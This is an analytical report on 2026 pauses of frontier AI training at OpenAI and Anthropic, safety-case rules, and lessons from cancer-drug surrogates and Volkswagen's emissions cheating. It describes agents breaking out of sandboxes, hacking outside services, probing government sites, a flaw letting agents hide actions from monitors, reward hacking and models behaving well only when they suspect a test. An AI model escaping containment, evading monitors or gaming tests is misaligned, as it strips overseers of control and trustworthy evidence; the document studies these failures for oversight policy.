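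The first halt followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to find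 weaknesses (red-teaming), and extended monitoring to more runs.

Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This monitoring applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An inspector could check fairly easily that a run has the monitor attached, but checking that the monitor catches what it should is harder.

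The alignment work is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, improving the reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about their actions. It described these steps but didn't report how much more honest the models had become.

### The largest run

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company intended to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, to see how the models behaved, test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Of the restart conditions for either halt, this was the closest to an item on an alignment checklist, but OpenAI didn't say which tests would supply the evidence or how much would be enough.

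The run restarted ten days later, on 28 August. OpenAI announced this on 1 September, writing that it had held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars for the safety and security of their training environment". It did not repeat the earlier phrase about evidence of alignment.

OpenAI may still have gathered that evidence. It listed stronger "alignment training and thresholds" as part of its work during the two-week pause, and it published some alignment results for Astra. In one test, an automatic reviewer refuses a command that the model tries to run during office work. The model can stop or look for a safer way, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never failed this test. However, the held run would train future versions of Astra, so these results were for a predecessor. Results from the smaller runs would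 have been more relevant, but OpenAI published none when it announced the restart.

A legal checklist would have the same difficulty, because nobody can test a model before the run that creates it. The evidence has to come from earlier models or smaller runs, and somebody has to judge whether good behaviour will persist through more training. OpenAI's plan was a sensible way to reduce the guesswork, but it would have been more convincing if the company had said beforehand what result would keep the run on hold.

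### The September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper article *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The monitoring therefore seems to have worked, although the network isolation had a flaw.

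OpenAI stopped that run and, some time in the next five days, decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT kept running. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

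OpenAI gave two versions of the condition for ending this halt. In its report on the incident, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes, OpenAI promised to wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming. In a statement that Condon quotes, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first version is much closer to a pass condition, because an outsider with access could test whether the gap was closed, but not whether OpenAI was confident.

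In the incident report, OpenAI also wrote that its "safety case" had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Writing down assumptions like these is useful because a single event can refute them, as happened here with the first, and few claims about alignment are so easy to refute.

The escape was also partly an alignment failure. According to 北京商报, the agent escaped even though the model's rewards already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI decided to abandon that run and start a new one with additional alignment measures, but neither version of the condition for ending the halt mentioned alignment.

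Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and the exercise also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. An early version of the story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, adds that the restart covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. (It dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake.)

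The largest run has probably resumed. The September halt presumably stopped it for a second time. If it was the run in which the agent escaped, it has ended, and a new run has replaced it or will. Otherwise, it was allowed to resume on 1 October with the other runs, though Reuters doesn't mention it specifically.

### Evidence of security and evidence of alignment

The table sets out the three restarts.

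| | Two-week pause | Largest planned run | September halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Before 18 August | 28 August | 1 October |
| Stated condition | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | First "more evidence of alignment", later safety and security requirements | Network gap fixed and more red-teaming done |
| Who wrote the condition | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who judged it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
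| Published evidence | Descriptions of new controls and of alignment work | Descriptions of new controls, and alignment tests of Astra | An account of containment and of the flaws that red-teaming found |
| Date of publication | 18 August | 1 September | 23 October |
| Subject of the evidence | Mostly security and monitoring | Security for this run, alignment for an earlier model | Security |

OpenAI has some internal checks. Under its 2025 framework, as OpenAI describes it, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But nobody outside the company has a vote. The evidence also came out after each restart, 22 days after the last one, which was too late for an outsider to object.

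The evidence is much stronger on security than on alignment. The headings in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's own account of the October restart, are all about containment. They cover an offline world for the models to work in, layers of isolation, and the ways red-teaming agents found to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet or communicate between tasks.

One explanation for the focus on security is that both incidents were breakouts, and a company whose models have broken out will naturally fix containment first. The other is that security is easier to check. If an agent gets out, containment has clearly failed, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may suspect it is being tested. Goodhart's law predicts that checkable conditions will crowd out the others. The rewording of the condition for the largest run fits that prediction,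 but it is a single case, and the first explanation accounts for much of it.

Even security was hard to establish. The August requirements missed the gap that the agent found in September. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes.

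OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published in November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage. Under research, it covers containing models in isolated environments, and under internal deployment, it covers testing alignment and monitoring behaviour. A company can reasonably work in that order, since a well-contained model can do little harm during training. But a checklist for frontier training would have to require evidence of alignment before the next run could start.

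### OpenAI's safety-case guidelines

On 28 September, in the middle of the second halt, OpenAI proposed a more general rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*: no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a detailed account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

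The first heading, technical safeguards, covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the company would review its training data automatically and by hand, and adjust the graders that assign rewards. It would use agents to find and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and would track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them. For containment, it would secure the isolated environments and the infrastructure they run on, keep attacking both to find flaws, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The monitoring would have to catch nearly all known kinds of misalignment. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

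Under the second heading, operational guidelines, a colleague would write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies would see the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. The company would also need a plan to pause all related training immediately if a problem such as a previously unknown security flaw might invalidate the case.

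The third heading covers investigations of serious misalignment. Researchers would look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. Staff could request the original records. The company would publish its findings and changes when the investigation ended, and would tell affected outsiders as early as possible. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also mentions a requirement that the company be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that it can undo the effects.

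Most of this would be an improvement on a statement of confidence. The automatic pause, in particular, prevents anyone from deciding that an alert can wait until after a deadline. But in 卜's account, the guidelines specify topics, procedures and powers rather than results. A company could review its data, tune its graders, file a dissent report and answer it, and still train a model that cheats. An inspector could confirm that each step had happened, which would make tick-box compliance easy.

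The vetoes may also add less than they seem to. Suppose each of three reviewers would approve a dangerous run half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same document and make the same mistakes, all three approve it half the time, no better than one reviewer. The dissent report could prevent this, provided its author can disagree with a vice president without fear of the consequences. Making leaders answerable for incidents rewards them for preventing incidents, but also for classifying them as minor.

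### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The announcement came in an essay that also proposes legislation. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He says Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

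Nobody could check the standard as written in that passage, which includes no test, score or reviewer and no criterion for extending the delay past January. It also mixes a condition with a date. If training waits for a standard, nobody can know beforehand that reaching it will take six weeks. The date may be only an estimate, which would make the words "at least" very important, or it may be the real rule. Finke rated fixed time limits as easy to verify but a poor guide to risk. But this one is hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily see when a company starts pretraining.

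One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages. Another commenter separately pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. According to 北京商报, Anthropic had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and suspended non-essential training after a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three escapes.

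### Costly restraint or unverifiable conditions

The main argument for taking these halts at face value is that they took more time and money than a company would need to spend just to look careful. Fortune (2026) reports that the summer pause delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, so other work waited longer. In September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models over an incident that it considered less severe than July's. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

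Sceptics can still point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions were adequate. The people who judged them also had release dates to meet. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the July incident to warn that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time.

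Outside auditors could settle some of these doubts. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. A month later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to keep that promise. OpenAI had just dismissed the three safety researchers, one of whom, Wang, had co-led its safety-case programme. They say they had acted within the company's norms, and worry that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access.

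An expensive halt is good evidence that a company is sincere, but poor evidence that its condition for restarting is sufficient. OpenAI had spent heavily on securing its training environment and apparently believed on 28 August that it was secure enough, but an agent still found a way out within a month.

### What a legal halt would change

The federal government did not set or judge any of these conditions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

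These halts are therefore weak evidence of how hard a company would work to get around a legal condition. OpenAI had no need to game a test for restarting, because it could restart whenever it judged that it was ready and reword the condition afterwards. A law would take away that freedom, and the company would then be under pressure to game the test itself. The halts were also too short to show how investors and staff would behave in the second year of one. The longest, on the largest run, lasted less than two months.

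A legal halt could work better in other respects. A regulator could demand to see the evidence before a restart and have someone else judge it. A company also would not have to stop while its domestic rivals continued.

A legal checklist might discourage disclosure, though. OpenAI itself reported the September escape, and training resumed within eleven days of it. If the report could have led to a failed checklist and months of renewed testing, OpenAI's managers would have had a strong reason to describe the escape as a minor configuration error.

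## How research effort moves toward results that can be checked quickly

OpenAI's halts in 2026 produced more evidence about security than about alignment, possibly because security is easier to check. There were too few halts to tell whether that was the reason, but cancer research offers a much larger sample. Drug companies also have to satisfy a government's pass condition, and they get results many years sooner for some cancers than for others.

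### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but not if most would survive for a decade. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) asked whether this difference steers companies away from the slower research.

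Two trials of prostate cancer treatments were published in 2011. The first enrolled patients whose cancer had spread through the body, followed them for a median of about a year, and took 3 years in total. The second enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of 9.1 years, and took 18 years in total. American patents last 20 years, and companies usually file them before trials begin. If the patent term starts when the trial does, a drug tested in 3 years has 17 years of patent-protected sales left, and one tested in 18 years has 2. US law allows an extension for time spent in trials, which would raise the 2 years to about 7. A private company paid for the short trial, and the government paid for the long one.

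The same pattern appears in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

| Type of patient | Share alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Low, but not recorded | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
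| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

Budish and his coauthors then divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Groups had 8.7% fewer trials for each additional ten percentage points in their five-year survival rate. Adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

This doesn't prove that slow trials discourage research, because better treatments for early cancers might be scientifically harder to develop, or patients might want new drugs most for the deadliest cancers. Blood cancers make it possible to test these explanations. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts surrogate endpoints, quick measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival. A trial for a mild leukaemia therefore needn't take much longer than one for a deadly leukaemia. Among 39 drug approvals with enough information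 to check, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% of the rest.

Budish and colleagues found that milder blood cancers do not attract fewer trials than deadly ones. If science or demand explained the pattern in other cancers, it should appear in blood cancers too. Their estimates also imply that blood cancers have about 2.1 times as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. The extra research seems to have helped patients. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while the gains for other cancers were concentrated among the deadly ones.

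Some preference for quick projects is reasonable, since patients also benefit from getting drugs sooner. The study compared companies with public funders to check whether companies favor quick projects too much. Both supported fewer trials where patients survived longer, but the drop was significantly steeper for companies. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

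Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year. They used blood cancers as a guide to what would have happened with shorter trials.

The total depends on whether other cancers would have responded as blood cancers did. Doctors can sample blood easily and often, which may help research on blood cancers regardless of how long trials take. But that advantage would apply to both mild and deadly blood cancers, so it wouldn't explain why mild ones get as much attention as deadly ones. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The study also can't separate the effect of patents from that of corporate impatience. An AI company waiting for a halt to end would have plenty of reason to be impatient, even without a patent running out.

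### What quick endpoints cost

The blood cancer result requires a surrogate that tracks survival, and most doctors agree that blood counts do. The protein PSA is a more doubtful surrogate. Its levels tend to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive, but it doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower PSA without helping the patient. Budish and colleagues warn that an invalid surrogate could attract more research without improving survival.

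The FDA has taken this risk deliberately since 1992. Its accelerated approval pathway lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 accelerated cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one drug and one use. It estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received these drugs during early access. Only 45% received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit.

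The FDA eventually gave regular approval to uses that covered 80% of these patients. At least a third of all the patients therefore took a drug that gained regular approval without evidence that it extended life. Some of these drugs may have improved patients' quality of life, which the estimate doesn't count. Even so, the drugs look much better judged by regular approvals than by survival data.

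Earlier follow-ups cited by Naci and colleagues were no more encouraging. One, covering 1992 to 2017, found a survival benefit for only 20% of the cancer uses it examined. Another found that 22% of uses approved between 2013 and 2023 later left the market for lack of evidence. Nearly half of the uses approved through the pathway between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, and more than half relied on a surrogate again for confirmation.

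The pathway still added about 76,000 years of life, according to Naci and colleagues, although three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, account for 68% of the total. Medicare paid an average of about $263,000 per year of life gained, from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Refusing all surrogates would have delayed the three best drugs along with the many that turned out to do little.

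*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers 102 uses that eventually gained regular approval, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to gain it fastest. A company whose drug has doubtful benefit has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial, because it can keep selling the drug in the meantime.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive. It reports that patients on most of the drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments, and suggests that randomised trials may not be the only way to confirm a benefit in rare conditions. However, most of the team works for the drug company Genentech, and patients who receive a new drug in ordinary practice may differ from those who don't.

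### Two items on the sample checklist

A checklist would probably affect alignment research in a similar way. An official test lets companies show results on an item sooner, so they do more work on it. Whether that helps depends on how much of the progress on the test carries over to the underlying problem. Suppose a test doubles the research on an item, which is roughly the difference in trial counts between blood cancers and other cancers. The item benefits as long as the average piece of research is more than half as useful as before. But the trial counts don't show where the extra researchers come from. If they leave other alignment problems, as the multitask model predicts when the two kinds of work compete, the loss there has to be subtracted from the gain.

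Reward hacking in programming is one of the easier items to check. A team can change its training method, run the model on thousands of tasks and inspect the solutions. Good behaviour in new situations is much harder to check, because the most direct evidence would come from months of real use.

Suppose an experiment on reward hacking takes a week, an experiment on behavior in new situations takes six months, and each experiment has a 5% chance of producing a useful advance. During a two-year halt, a team could run 104 experiments on reward hacking or 4 on new situations. The chance of at least one advance would be 99.5% for reward hacking and 19% for new situations. A manager who needed to show progress would put most of the staff on reward hacking, even if the other problem were more dangerous.

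The halt continues until every item on the checklist passes, so developers will probably turn to the slow items they have neglected once the quick ones are done. This is an advantage over drug approval, under which a company can ignore prevention forever, but it doesn't extend to problems that aren't on the list.

Companies would then press the regulator to accept a quicker test for the slow item, such as good behaviour in 500 simulated emergencies, and they could fairly point out that waiting years for direct evidence has drawbacks. The regulator might respond as the FDA did, by granting a provisional pass and requiring confirmation later. The record of confirmatory trials suggests that many developers would be slow to provide that confirmation once training had resumed. The FDA can take a bad drug off the market, and the AI regulator could similarly order a company to stop using a model,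 but the company would keep what it had learned from training the model.

### Where alignment research goes now

Alignment researchers already choose some problems much more often than others, even without an official list. One count covers the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last conference of 2026. An AI model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

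| Area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Oversight of work people cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control (keeping a possibly misaligned model from doing harm) | 9 | 0.4% |
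| Everything else | 116 | 5% |

The paper counts partly fit the idea that researchers prefer quick results. Robustness and red-teaming make up a quarter of the papers, and in both areas researchers can count successful attacks. Deception, where the right answer is hard to establish, has 34 papers in eight years. But the largest area is interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks when Ren and colleagues looked in 2024. Researchers evidently choose problems for other reasons too, perhaps including curiosity and the low cost of studying small models.

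The conference count also leaves out company reports, workshop papers and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* covers more of this work, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. It links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to corrigibility, which roughly matches the sample checklist's item on correction and shutdown. Its section on testing lists 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities or tendencies and 11 on whether models understand their own situation, even though a model that recognises a test can undermine the results for every item.

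Even within interpretability, some researchers have moved toward results they can check. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple tools and feedback from proxy tasks to work on concrete problems such as detecting hidden goals. Its supporters have set aside the older ambition of fully reverse-engineering a model, which may well be a good decision because that ambition might be unattainable. But if many researchers make the same choice, a checklist written now would probably define interpretability by what the simple tools can do, and fewer people would be left to object.

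Much less is known about how companies divide their safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week. The estimate is Anthropic's own and doesn't split the 6% by subproblem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that such figures would probably change if companies agreed to slow down.

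Because the figure is so low, Anthropic could double the computing power for safety by moving about one-sixteenth of what it uses for other research. During a halt, much of the capacity for frontier training would be idle, so work on listed problems wouldn't have to take chips from unlisted ones. Experienced alignment researchers would be harder to find than chips, and a company would probably assign them to whatever was delaying its next model.

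### The dispute over perplexity

Developers are already arguing about whether a measurable limit on a model's capability would push research in the wrong direction. Such a limit wouldn't be an item on an alignment checklist, but the incentives are similar.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and usually a more capable model.

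In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use perplexity as a shared yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone". On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

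Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect the measured loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and the difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

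A company could game a limit on perplexity by making its model look worse than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company could try a milder version. Suppose perplexity may not fall below 8 and a new model would score 7. If one particular word makes up 1% of the test text, the company could make the model about 630,000 times less likely to predict that word. This would raise the model's perplexity to 8 and leave almost all its other abilities unchanged.

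Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning matters more for a checklist. Models learn to reward hack at that stage, so a limit on pretraining could move effort toward methods that make alignment harder. This is a forecast, and Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI. But OpenAI's Pachocki had also acknowledged that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, though they add that companies could stockpile better algorithms under this limit, as they could during a halt. They argue that a number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, and that auditors could read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities. They also think a first working standard would make it easier to add limits on other kinds of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good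 candidate for one of several measures.

The milestone for lifting the limit is the part of the proposal most like a checklist item. Perplexity has a formula and years of published data, but there is no agreed way to measure the ability to understand and monitor a model. If companies adopted the proposal soon, their rule for when to continue would probably be vague, even though they would have a precise rule for when to stop.

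### How crowding could help

A clear target can also bring in people who would otherwise work on something else. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to one of the organisations or funders in the count, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Newcomers can contribute more easily when they can test whether they have improved on earlier work. The count doesn't show that tests attracted them, though, and the spread of chatbots is at least as likely a reason.

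AI systems could benefit even more than human newcomers. EconoTimes reported that in the same week of July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power, about twice as much as went to safety. An AI agent can try thousands of training methods overnight if a program can score each one, so work on a well-defined checklist item might progress much faster than with human researchers alone.

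The agents would be just as quick to find flaws in the scoring program. They also can't speed up evidence that takes time to arrive. In the earlier example, if agents cut a reward-hacking experiment from a week to a day, a two-year halt would allow 730 of those experiments, but still only 4 on behaviour in new situations. A manager would have even more reason to favour the reward-hacking item.

Doctors trust blood counts because they can compare them with how long many thousands of patients lived. To validate an alignment test the same way, researchers would need to compare many models' scores with how those models later behaved. They have few such records today, and they would gather new ones more slowly if a halt kept developers from training the models the test is meant to judge.

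## What official inquiries found in cars, aircraft and military safety

Car and aircraft regulators have far better data on real outcomes than alignment researchers do, but they have approved products that turned out to pollute heavily or kill people. After the worst cases, investigators obtained internal documents, questioned staff and learned in detail how a company had won approval. Outsiders can't yet learn how an AI developer passed its checks in that much detail.

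### Diesel cars that recognised the test

A company needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company must submit results for each model year and group of vehicles from a published federal test that measures pollutants including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. A driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Using one schedule for every car makes the results comparable, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the test will involve.

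The company must also describe and justify every device that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The EPA won't certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected whether a car was on test rollers or on the road, according to the Justice Department's account as relayed by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The EPA's 2015 notice of violation lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure as the software's inputs. On rollers, a car can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel. When the inputs matched the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it weakened them. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts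 about 590,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that clean diesels were feasible by testing diesels sold under the stricter American limits (Thiruvengadam, 2019). It gave West Virginia University a contract of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) then drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. One Volkswagen exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to the university's news service (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the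 standard, so road conditions didn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

The team delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen offered a recall but admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the readings. It told them that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. This supports having a legal checklist, since a regulator who can withhold approval of the next product can demand answers that a university can't. But the regulators knew what to ask only because somebody had measured the cars outside the laboratory. The penalties came to $4.3 billion, according to the title of the Justice Department's announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

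The counterpart to Volkswagen's software on an alignment checklist is a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, and some models already voice such suspicions. The AI case is harder in two ways. First, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately and argued about it in meetings, so prosecutors had documents and witnesses, whereas a model could learn such behavior in training without anyone intending it. Second, NOx is the same gas in the laboratory and on the road, and one kind of instrument measures it in both places, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring a model's honesty in both tests and ordinary use.

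### Other makers and the road test

Volkswagen's cheating explains only part of the excess pollution. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 of the newest diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the limit in Euro 6, the European standard then coming into force. *Research reveals diesel exhaust dirtier, more damaging to health than previously thought* (Kandel, 2017) describes a later ICCT study of major markets, which found that diesel cars and vans averaged 2.3 times their limits in real driving and heavy vehicles averaged 1.45 times theirs.

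| Vehicles | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| One Volkswagen, US limit | 15 to 35 |
| Another Volkswagen, US limit | 5 to 20 |
| 15 new diesel cars, mostly European, Euro 6 limit | About 7 on average |
| Diesel cars and vans in major markets, local limits | 2.3 on average |

The multiples aren't directly comparable, because the US limit is about 0.043 grams per kilometre and the Euro 6 limit is 0.08. A car that emits 0.8 grams per kilometre is at 10 times the European limit and about 18 times the American one.

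Much of the European gap arose without software that recognised the test. The European laboratory cycle of the time lasted about 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and consisted mostly of gentle acceleration in mild temperatures. A manufacturer could tune an engine to be clean under those conditions and leave it dirty under others. Even a different laboratory test could expose this. Turpen reports in *International Test of Diesel Engines Finds Disparaging Emissions Results* that results differed widely when the ICCT compared two laboratory cycles on 73 Euro 6 diesels.

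The line between tuning and cheating was also unclear. European law allowed a car to reduce its emission controls to protect the engine, and for years regulators let some manufacturers do so whenever the weather was outside a mild range. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that software which kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C counted as a defeat device. High road emissions alone don't show whether a manufacturer cheated. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, measured Jeeps at 4 to 8 times the US standard and a Ram pickup at up to about 25 times. These results resemble the lawful European gap, but US authorities accused the vehicles' maker, Fiat Chrysler, of using undisclosed software too.

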